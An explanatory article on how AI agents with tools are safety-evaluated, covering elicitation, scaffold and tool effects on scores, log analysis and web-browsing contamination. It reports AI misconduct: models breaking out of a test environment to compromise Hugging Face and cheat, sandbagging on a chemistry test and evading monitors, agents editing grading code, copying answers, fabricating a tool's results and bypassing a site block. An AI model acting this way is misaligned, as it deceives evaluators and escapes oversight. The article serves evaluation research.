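# Safety Evaluation of AI Agents with External Tools: Tool Access, Uplift, Benchmark Scores and Precautionary Thresholds

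## What a safety evaluation of an AI agent is meant to decide

In a safety evaluation of an AI agent, a developer or an outside body such as a government institute uses tests and judgement to try to find out whether the system could help cause severe harm and what protections it needs before people use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tests for such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, also counts single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The evaluation has to end in a decision to release the system, restrict it, hold it back, or test further.

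### Models, tools, scaffolds and agents

Suppose someone asks an AI system to find the cheapest train from Leeds to Edinburgh on Friday and put the journey in her calendar. The model is the part that reads the request and writes a reply. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It can explain how to look up a train, or guess the fare from its training data, but it cannot open a timetable. For that it needs tools, meaning anything outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a browser, a terminal for running commands or the calendar program. The scaffold is the software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model instructions and a list of the available tools, passes the model's requests to them, returns the results and keeps a record of earlier steps. An agent is this whole arrangement running in a loop, with the model choosing an action,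 seeing the result and choosing again until the journey is in the calendar. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 sets of safety tests, defines an agent in much the same way, as a model that reasons and plans, with components for perception, action and memory.

Unlike a chatbot, which can only state the wrong fare, an agent with access to a payment card can buy the wrong ticket. Li and colleagues point out that an agent's actions can be irreversible, that harm can build up over a chain of steps, and that an agent reads web pages and emails where outsiders may have planted instructions. A safety evaluation therefore assesses the model together with its tools and scaffold, and the same model can be part of several quite different systems.

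### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators cannot test whether an agent would help cause a catastrophe by letting it try, so they use substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the usual procedure: evaluators work out how the system could cause harm, design proxies for the harmful tasks, try to get the system to do them, and take some protective action if it succeeds.

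The first step is to produce a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm, by what route, and what the AI system would contribute. One threat model might describe a small criminal group that uses an agent to break into company networks. The proxy tasks could then be break-ins on practice networks that the evaluators built, and the score might be 6 successes out of 20. Someone must work out what that score means for the threat before it can be used to make a decision.

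Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a dangerous capability. It can add slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no single score determines its conclusion. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group examines whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. Company leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

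Developers publish the outcome in a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards that is released with the model. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI reported that the advisory group had reviewed the results and found that neither model reached "High", the lower of the company's two danger thresholds, in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement.

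In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating both models and safeguards at three stages (research, use by the company's own staff, and release), with a safety review before each move to the next. A single check just before release comes too late to prevent the damage a system can do before customers use it.

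### Can do, tends to do, and does behind safeguards

Asking whether an agent is safe combines three questions that need different tests. The first is what the system can do when it tries, called its capability. The second is how likely it is to take a given kind of action when it could, called its propensity. The third is what it does with its safeguards in place, such as training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, and limits on who has access.

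A model's capability (what it is able to do) and its propensity (what it tends to do) can pose separate risks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that a model may be dangerous while doing exactly what a malicious user wants, and may disobey its instructions without being able to do much harm. It is the second part, on significant capabilities, of a two-part guide published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The worrying case is a model that can do serious harm and also acts against its instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident showed both that the models were capable of breaking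 in and that they had a propensity to do so without being asked.

Propensity is the harder of the two to measure. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains, testers must establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which a list of completed tasks cannot show. One approach is to simulate that opportunity. *PropensityBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives models 6,648 simulated dangerous tools across 5,874 scenarios and applies pressure such as scarce resources. Under pressure, models frequently chose the high-risk tools, even though they could not have carried out the dangerous actions unaided. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real deployments, where the pressures differ and the tools work.

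Developers often run capability tests on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that attempts whatever the tester asks. If an agent with its normal training completes none of 20 harmful tasks, it may be unable to do them or it may be refusing. Refusals are a safeguard, and they can fail, because users find wordings that get past them and someone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can train them away. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version with a negligible rate of refusals, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. It then tests the safeguards separately. The drawback is that the tested version is deliberately less restrained than the one on sale. OpenAI's account of the July incident acknowledged that the models involved were running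 with reduced refusals on cyber tasks.

### What a failed test supports

When an agent fails its proxy tasks, the tempting conclusion is "it failed the test, so it cannot do this". Barnett and Thiergart identified this as an implicit assumption of the whole procedure. As an argument it needs four premises:

1. The tasks represent the threat: any system able to cause the harm would also be able to do the tasks.
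2. Elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolds, computing time or further training, and it is adequate if a system able to do the tasks would have done them in the test.
3. The tested system matches the deployed one.
4. Nobody will improve the system later.

The first two assumptions establish the result for the day of the test. If the system could have done the tasks, the testers would have seen it do them. They did not, so it could not do the tasks and therefore could not cause the harm. The assumption that the deployed system matches the tested one extends this result to the product, and the assumption that the system does not improve later extends it to the future. If any of the four assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true.

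The premise about tasks is that a system must be able to succeed at the proxy task to succeed at the real one. This is false if the system can take a route the evaluators didn't expect, as when a burglar who fails a lock-picking exam gets in through an open window. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators must have thought of every relevant route. They think this may be achievable for misuse by people, given enough expert knowledge, but much harder for a system acting on its own, which might find routes that no human considered.

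Elicitation can fail because the testers lacked time or skill, or because the model held back. The first part of the guide, on misalignment, describes an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in which a model taking a chemistry test read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. The model reasoned that it should answer only some of the questions correctly. CSIS stresses that the situation was staged, but the experiment shows that a model can score low for reasons other than inability.

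The main difficulty with tools is that the deployed system may no longer match the tested one. If the travel agent above was tested with only a timetable search, the finding that it cannot spend money is no longer informative once the company connects a payment service. OpenAI treats significant new features, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers train it further, as changes that can require a new assessment. This policy helps more with changes the developer makes than with tools that customers connect themselves, and CSIS concedes that no laboratory can test every deployment context.

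The premise that the tasks represent the threat is less secure when agents can work together, because evaluators have usually written the tasks for one agent working alone. Several agents can divide a job, check each other's work or pass on what they have found. Li and colleagues list collusion and cascading errors among the effects that tests of a single agent cannot predict. According to one timeline of the Hugging Face case that CSIS cites, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack, after the developer had accidentally given them impossible tasks.

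Human users also weaken the premise about tasks, because a test may require the agent to complete a whole operation while a real attacker needs help with only part of it. CSIS compares the harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's skills, money, equipment and contacts to a partly built ladder. An agent that could never reach the gate alone may supply the one rung that a trained expert lacks. A failed solo test is therefore weak evidence of how little uplift the agent provides, where uplift is the difference the system makes to what a person can achieve.

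Users also undermine the premise that nobody will improve the system, because they write better prompts, build new scaffolds and, where they can, train the model further. Evaluators can try to make such improvements first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI tried this on a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers removed its refusals, trained it further in the dangerous subject areas, and gave it tools and extra scaffolding. The strengthened versions still scored below o3 across the company's internal tests, and o3 was itself below the High threshold. This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because the researchers tested improvements instead of assuming that nobody would make them. But it covers only the methods that one well-equipped team knew in 2025, and downloaded weights cannot be recalled when better methods appear.

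### Why a lower bound is not enough

Developers acknowledge that their tests can miss capabilities. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and repeated the point in its 2026 governance document. If an agent breaks into a practice network, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions, even if it later fails, whereas a failure shows only that one attempt did not work.

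A lower bound on an agent's ability can show that the agent needs stronger safeguards, but it cannot by itself show that the agent can do without them. Suppose a developer decides that any system able to complete 60% of a set of realistic break-in tasks needs stronger safeguards. Leaving chance variation aside, a score of 65% would show that the agent is over the threshold. If the developer's best efforts get only 40% out of the agent, its true ability could still be 45% or 80%. To conclude that the agent is below the threshold, the developer needs an upper bound under 60%, which the test does not provide.

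A model's true capability can be far above the lower bound that tests establish. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a case in which a new scaffold raised the share of a class of software flaws that the same model could exploit from 5% to 71%. AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises developers' safety policies, objects in its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests give a lower bound on capabilities, when their purpose is to establish an upper bound.

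Some tests come closer than others to showing the upper limit of what an agent can do. OpenAI says that certain evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although passing them does not establish that it has. A written exam on basic network security would work this way. An agent that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to manage a sophisticated attack, but one that answers them all may still be unable to carry one out. Using the exam to help rule out a threshold still depends on all four premises, since the exam is useful only if the knowledge is necessary for an attack, the agent was really trying, and nobody gives it reference material afterwards.

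This problem is partly avoidable for misuse by people, because the ceiling has to cover only what attackers could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. If evaluators have a helpful-only version, further training and expert staff, and the attackers have a monitored account, then the evaluators' failure to find a dangerous ability is meaningful evidence that the attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but set two conditions that they think current practice does not meet. The evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, which is plausible against amateurs and doubtful against states, and the weights must stay secure. The comparison does not work for harm that an agent causes on its own, because the agent may be able to use abilities that its evaluators never drew out.

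Researchers disagree about what should happen when a developer cannot justify the premises. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and to halt development of high-risk systems if the defence is inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so the rule would in practice stop a good deal of work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also starts from what a measurement supports and which assumptions rule out other interpretations of it, but makes the evidence required depend on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. On that view, a developer can be justified in acting, for instance by adding safeguards, without knowing exactly why an agent failed its test.

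## How tools and scaffolds change what is being tested

### What a score belongs to

A result such as "the agent completed 8 of 20 tasks" is for a combination of five things: the model, its tools, the scaffold that connects them, its permissions (which sites it may visit, which files it may change, when it must ask a person first) and the computing budget for each attempt. The same model can score differently if any of the other four changes, so scores can be used to compare two models only if those four match. A score is informative about a product only to the extent that the product resembles the tested combination.

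OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent, released in July 2025, that combines a new model in the same family as o3 with a remote web browser, a terminal, and connections to services such as Google Drive. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network requests to uses such as downloading images and certain official datasets, and switched off the product's memory so that attackers could not use it to extract data. OpenAI said it might revisit both restrictions. Lifting them would change the system customers use without changing the model.

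An agent's score also depends on its computing budget, which is easy to overlook. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that cybersecurity agents improve log-linearly with the number of tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) they use. This means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks on a million tokens per attempt, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. It would then complete 40% on ten million tokens and 50% on a hundred million. The 30% score is correct for the million-token budget, but it understates what the agent can do in general because that budget cut it off too early. Whether an attacker would use a larger budget is an open question.

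Many safety tests examine only the model. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object to tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In their invented example, a test tells a model that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it can access the company's file system, then asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent actually in that position would receive the news in one message among many, mixed in with lunch plans, emails and file listings, and no one would have suggested copying itself as an option. Because the inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ, the model's answer need not predict the agent's behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that only experiments can establish how well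 answers predict behaviour.

### How much the scaffold matters

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed). Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results.

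Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of answers counted as safe when the models answered directly, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic are within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent, but the map-reduce drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) exceeds it.

The prompts suggest that splitting up a task made the model appear less safe by changing the format of the questions, rather than by making the model itself less safe. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually lost the answer options. Gringras found option markers in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five of the inputs at any later position where a copy of the model answered a sub-question. Those copies were in effect answering open questions,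 and a final step had to convert their replies into one of the original options.

To test the effect of answer format alone, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms, for 4,400 answers in all. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers. The first three rows are safety tests, and the last two are comparisons without safety content. Gringras computed the differences before rounding.

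| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

This second experiment also included a scaffold in which three copies of the model each saw the whole question. When the format stayed the same, this scaffold made almost no difference. The number of multiple-choice answers that passed was 772 of 1,100 both with and without it, and for open-ended answers the counts were 837 with it and 843 without. Changing the format moved the score by up to 20 points. This is good evidence that format explains much of the map-reduce drop, but not proof, since the two experiments used different scaffolds. Changing the format also changed the grader, because software extracted the multiple-choice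 answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. A model could therefore appear 20 points less sycophantic with no change in its underlying tendencies.

The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across models rose by only 0.4. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration they intend to use. One weakness of the study is that Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, wrote most of the testing software. With Opus left out, the map-reduce drop was smaller but still 5.6 points.

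Two of these three scaffolds had little effect on average, but a model could answer any of the questions in a single reply, and the only tools were a calculator, a text search over the question itself and a scratchpad. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) instead used GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted 139 of its questions three times with each of three scaffolds, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. One scaffold was ReAct. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

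Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffolds. On the harder questions, it got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Those figures exclude runs disrupted by a software fault at Anthropic's end. If every disrupted run counts as a wrong answer, the gap falls from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Even a 14-point gap matters to a developer who has set a threshold. With disrupted runs excluded, a 60% threshold would put Opus below the line with ReAct and well above it with the planner, actor and rater.

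Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the disrupted runs excluded, the prediction held for the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the smallest Claude model to 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and the largest model had the widest gap. Developers therefore can't assume that better models will make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

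It is less clear how much of this comes from the scaffolds and how much from the tools. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but the ReAct runs kept a ready-made set with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 and 3.6 relative to ReAct. They are rather different scaffolds but gave nearly the same improvement, which would make sense if much of it came from the tools they shared. Some other results don't have this problem. Using identical tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 75.2% of the harder questions right with the planner, actor and rater and 86.0% with the plan-first scaffold, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The plan-first scaffold was Gemini's best, but on the easier questions Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 22.6% with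 it, clearly worse than with the other two.

The data company LatchBio tested AI agents on long biology data-analysis tasks with different scaffolds. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 out of 63 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, and 13 with another scaffold, PI. GPT-5.4 scored higher with PI (6) than with OpenAI's Codex (2). These differences are small enough to be chance. The GPT-5.5 result is more telling, because the model had the same total with both scaffolds but solved different tasks.

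### Knowledge, code and refusals

An agent may fail a biology task that requires writing and running code because it lacks the biological knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but can't get the code to work. The difference matters for safety because a user who can program may supply the coding skill the agent lacks. *Same Biology, Different Scores* tries to separate the two causes with a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks, including some matched pairs with the same scientific content in which only one task requires code. Some models scored near the top without code and near the bottom with it, and the ranking of the models could also change.

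Suppose model A scores 90% without code and 10% with it, while model B scores 70% and 50%. B looks more dangerous when tested as an agent working alone, though A may be more helpful to someone who can program but knows little biology. Which ranking a developer should use depends on the threat model. The paper had only two matched pairs and describes its evidence as preliminary, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how common they are. Access to code tools could also make results worse on tasks that relied heavily on reasoning.

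It also found that some models refused tasks when a tool interface was present but attempted the same tasks when it was absent. An evaluator who counts these refusals as wrong answers would conclude that a model lacked knowledge it would have used in a plain chat. Testing a helpful-only version of the model guards against this error if its training removed refusals both with and without tools.

Agents do not always use the tools they are given. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, recorded how often agents with search tools answered from memory instead. DeepSeek-V4 made no tool call in 31.3% of cases over 1,969 questions. On a harder set, its share rose to 62%, while GLM-5.1 made none in 65% of cases and Qwen3.6 in 22%. If an evaluator labelled these results "with search", the first two models' scores on the harder set would mostly measure their memory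 or readiness to give up. Similarly, only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with detailed records in Gringras's study contained a tool call, so the scaffold's small average effect partly reflects how seldom the models used its tools.

A tool's effect on the average score can be much smaller than its effect on the runs where the agent uses it. If a tool adds 20 points when used, and the agent uses it in a quarter of its runs, the average rises by only 5. An attacker who tells the agent to use the tool every time might get closer to 20. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test by its author's team of whether a retrieval tool helped coding agents. On one otherwise well-designed task, the agent with the tool finished without using it, so both groups had in effect received the same treatment, and the team dropped the task from the comparison. Evaluators should therefore record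 actual use as well as access. But they cannot simply discard every run without a tool call, because agents may use tools mainly on questions they find hard. According to the same paper, such an exclusion rule needs the same protection as any other filter that researchers apply after seeing the results.

### Broken tools and shortcuts

Tools can make an agent's score misleadingly low or high. A capable agent can fail a task because its search tool returns errors, and an incapable one may pass because its terminal gives it access to the grading program. The final score doesn't reveal either problem, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators must read the logs: the instructions the agent received, every action it took and the result, and how the grader decided the score.

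Researchers read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports by several evaluation organisations. To explain low scores, they cite work in which tool-use errors accounted for more than 50% of failed tasks, and other work in which adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10%. Grading errors also lowered scores. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict numerical limits in another benchmark led to a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5. Part of the problem is that most tools were made for people. Anthropic's *agents in biology* points out that agents run into difficulties wherever they work in environments built solely for human use.

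The log-analysis paper also documents inflated scores. Agents took the finished code from a project's version history, returned a hard-coded answer, or read a figure from a text file when the task was to run the program that produces it. Some altered the evaluation code to report success, and others found the answers online. The paper gives examples of these shortcuts but does not report how often they occurred. Its percentages for tool errors come from particular benchmarks, so they do not establish how often evaluations in general go wrong.

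Both kinds of error can affect one test at once. Suppose the logs of the agent that completed 8 of 20 tasks show that a broken tool caused 6 of the 12 failures and that 3 of the 8 successes were shortcuts. Only 5 successes and 6 failures are then certain. The other 9 tasks could have gone either way in a proper test, so the agent's true score could be anywhere from 25% to 70%, a range that can't be seen from the reported 40%. A shortcut can also matter to a safety evaluator in its own right, since an agent that fails a biology or software task but alters its own grading has shown a more worrying ability than the one being tested.

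Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from the airline part of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measured performance of leading agents by nearly 50%. The logs also contained failures that could do serious harm with real customers, which the pass rate alone did not distinguish from harmless ones. Improving the benchmark in advance would have helped, but they argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut a more capable agent will find. Reviewers and the software they rely on can also miss problems in the logs.

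Before ChatGPT agent was released, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, had eight people test a helpful-only version through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. OpenAI published the findings in the system card. SecureBio picked ten questions from each of two private benchmarks, one on practical work with pathogens and one on molecular biology. During testing, the product seemed to change. The agent had been carrying out long sequences of searching, reasoning and running code, but it began to answer after one short step of about 15 seconds. It then scored lower than o3 on those questions. SecureBio did not establish the cause, but the low scores clearly came from a system that had stopped working as an agent. Without a record of the agent's behaviour, a reader could have concluded that ChatGPT agent knew less biology than o3.

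The other failure came in a task that called for a biological design tool to generate protein sequences. The agent could not install or run the tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. A grader who looked only for plausible output might have passed the agent. Failing it would be correct, but would be weak evidence about its ability to use the tool, because the tool never ran. The log does show a propensity to misreport, which is a danger to users and to evaluators who rely on the agent's own account of its work.

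OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later included a test for this kind of behaviour. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable, and OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is very simple, and a model that discloses a missing search tool may still disguise a failed installation.

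### Whether strong elicitation can bound the risk

An evaluator who repairs broken tools, removes shortcuts and tries several scaffolds will get closer to measuring what the model can do. It is harder to show that no attacker could get much more out of the model.

In March 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for estimating what a model could achieve with plausible later improvements, without doing all the work of making them in advance. The evaluator starts with the best available tools and scaffold, improves them on a set of practice tasks, and then runs the real test. METR divided the remaining failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy, general fix. The evaluator fixes them and reruns the task, or counts the task as a success. Real failures, such as misunderstanding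 a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice tasks but counts them as failures in the test. Trade-offs, such as a browsing tool misreading a few unusual websites, have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. The evaluator may treat these as either spurious or real.

Under this procedure, the evaluator of the agent with 8 successes in 20 would discount the 3 that came from shortcuts, repair the broken tool and repeat the 6 tasks it had spoiled. Counting those 6 as successes instead would give a score of 11 out of 20, or 55%. An evaluator who did this would be deliberately risking an overestimate of the agent's ability, which is the safer mistake when the result is used to decide whether a system needs protection. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically,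 and ideally another team then tries to prove them wrong.

METR presented all this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. Starace's later results support the instruction to try several scaffolds and use the best. The declaration is weaker than it may sound, because it reflects only what the evaluators know how to do, and attackers may know other methods.

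Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* turns this into a comparison between testers and attackers. Redwood Research, a group that studies safeguards against untrustworthy AI systems, proposes that developers replace each person they worry about with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The testers are at least as good as the expected attackers at getting harmful work out of this system.
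2. The testers tried as hard as the attackers would, and got no further than a certain score.
3. So the attackers would get no further either.

Barnett and Thiergart accepted a similar comparison in principle. Redwood's example compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with lone terrorists. The contractors outnumber the likely pool of such terrorists, and each is probably more skilled, so the first premise is believable for attackers of this kind.

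Test results depend on the number of attempts as well as the testers' skill. If a way of using the agent succeeds once in 200 tries on average, a team that makes 100 attempts has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed. Attackers who make 1,000 attempts between them will almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers therefore need to match the combined effort of all the attackers they represent.

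Redwood applies the proposal only to a fixed model in a fixed environment, and admits that a developer probably cannot hire people to stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. If outsiders publish a better scaffold after the evaluation, attackers can use it even though the testers could not. Redwood therefore suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. The testers can read the same published research as a lone terrorist, so they should remain at least as capable each time. But this works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the company can still restrict it after a bad result.

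Even with a secure model, the bound can go out of date between tests. If a developer repeats its evaluation every three months and a scaffold that adds 15 points appears two weeks after the latest evaluation, the old figure will be too low for about ten weeks. Developers can leave a margin for such improvements, or watch for new scaffolds and test early. In Starace's comparison, the scaffold that worked best with one model worked worst with another, so developers who test early should probably not rely on last year's best scaffold.

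The comparison between testers and attackers also assumes that the model responds to both in the same way. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In a test of propensity, this can make the model look better behaved than it will be in use. In a test of capability, deliberate underperformance makes the score too low, and skilled testers may not be able to correct it. The bound on attackers would still hold if the model underperformed equally for everyone, but it fails if the model gives real users what it withheld from testers.

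Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem from the skill of human attackers. Training a helpful-only version should remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, as long as the training includes some of them. It gives less assurance that a model isn't underperforming on only a few important tasks. According to the post, models at the time were not capable enough to underperform so selectively.

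By September 2026, it was harder to assume that a model was trying its best in an evaluation. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Those monitors read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading it. The result shows that Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to, but it is not evidence that Astra did so of its own accord in the tests that informed its release. OpenAI also found that, overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, evaluators can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as strong evidence that a model was trying. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limits on its alignment results, and six days after the release it added a warning that a lack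 of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Adding testers or improving scaffolds does little to solve this, because the missing evidence is about the model itself. Redwood suggests checking whether a score falls suspiciously below the trend of earlier models, or whether a model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind. These checks work best for abilities that improve predictably, and Redwood accepts that many may not.

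## Web access: finding an answer or solving the problem

An agent that holds back in a test scores below its real ability. Web access can cause the opposite error, because the answers to many tests are online. In a chemistry exam where pupils can use the internet, a pupil who finds the mark scheme and copies it gets the same full marks as one who looks up a boiling point and then does the calculation, but only the second has shown some knowledge of chemistry.

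### Copied answers, hints and research

OpenAI ran into this problem in early 2025 with deep research, an agent built on an early version of o3 that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) calls the problem browsing-based contamination. Many of the company's safety tests measure whether a model can reason or solve problems, and a model that retrieves a solution can score well without that ability. Developers already tried to keep test questions and answers out of training data to prevent contamination, but an agent that browses can still read answer keys, marking guides, finished code and discussions of the test while taking it.

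The clearest cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a secret text called the flag. People who have solved these exercises often publish write-ups explaining how. An agent may find the write-up of its own exercise and copy the flag without breaking into anything, which is plainly contamination and fairly easy to detect. If the agent finds only part of a write-up, or the exercise's source code, and does the rest of the work itself, the case is harder to judge, especially if it wasn't looking for the solution. An agent may also search for the solution but find only write-ups of other exercises and learn a technique from them, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

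Whether a result is contaminated depends on the information the agent received, even if it wasn't trying to cheat. An agent that finds the flag by accident has a contaminated result, but the result is clean if the agent searches for the flag and finds nothing useful, though the search may be relevant to a test of propensity. OpenAI excludes write-ups of the same exercise because nothing like them would exist for a new problem. A company network that nobody has attacked before has no published solution, but any attacker can look up general techniques.

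OpenAI measured the effect on more than 100 public exercises. It compared the success rate per attempt before and after removing the attempts in which deep research had found hints or flags for the exercise it was working on.

| Level of exercise | With browsing (%) | With contaminated attempts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9 | 59.1 |
| Collegiate | 56.8 | 39.0 |
| Professional | 29.6 | 17.7 |

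After the removals, the model's success rates with browsing were within the margin of error of its rates without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the improvement from browsing came mainly from contamination. This conclusion is convincing for these exercises, but OpenAI had checked that all of them could be solved offline and had downloaded the necessary software in advance. Browsing might still help someone attacking a real company, who may need to read about flaws in the particular software the company runs.

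Contamination inflates scores more when an agent gets several attempts, because the agent needs to find the answer online only once. If an agent had a 20% chance of finding the flag online in each attempt, its chance of finding it at least once in 12 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. When OpenAI gave deep research 12 attempts at each exercise, it solved 55% of the collegiate exercises without browsing and 91% with browsing.

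Access to published answers does not always raise the score. Deep research scored the same with and without browsing: 68% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and 11% on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI considers both benchmarks contaminated. The equal scores are good evidence that the agent was not copying answers, though they could also arise if browsing helped on some tasks and distracted the agent on others.

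A model with web access can be marked wrong for a correct answer. When asked about a well-known person's children, deep research sometimes named more children than the answer key listed, because the key was out of date. On a set of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4%, while o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. OpenAI looked into the difference and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading.

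### Blocking, filtering and unpublished tests

The simplest remedy is to block the sites that contain the answers. This works only if the evaluator knows where the answers are, and someone may have copied them to another page or posted new ones recently. Blocking too much can also cut agents off from ordinary tools and documentation, which may be on the same sites as write-ups. Capable agents can also get around a block. In an October 2026 experiment, evaluators prevented agents from connecting directly to a certain website, but one agent read its pages through an outside service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

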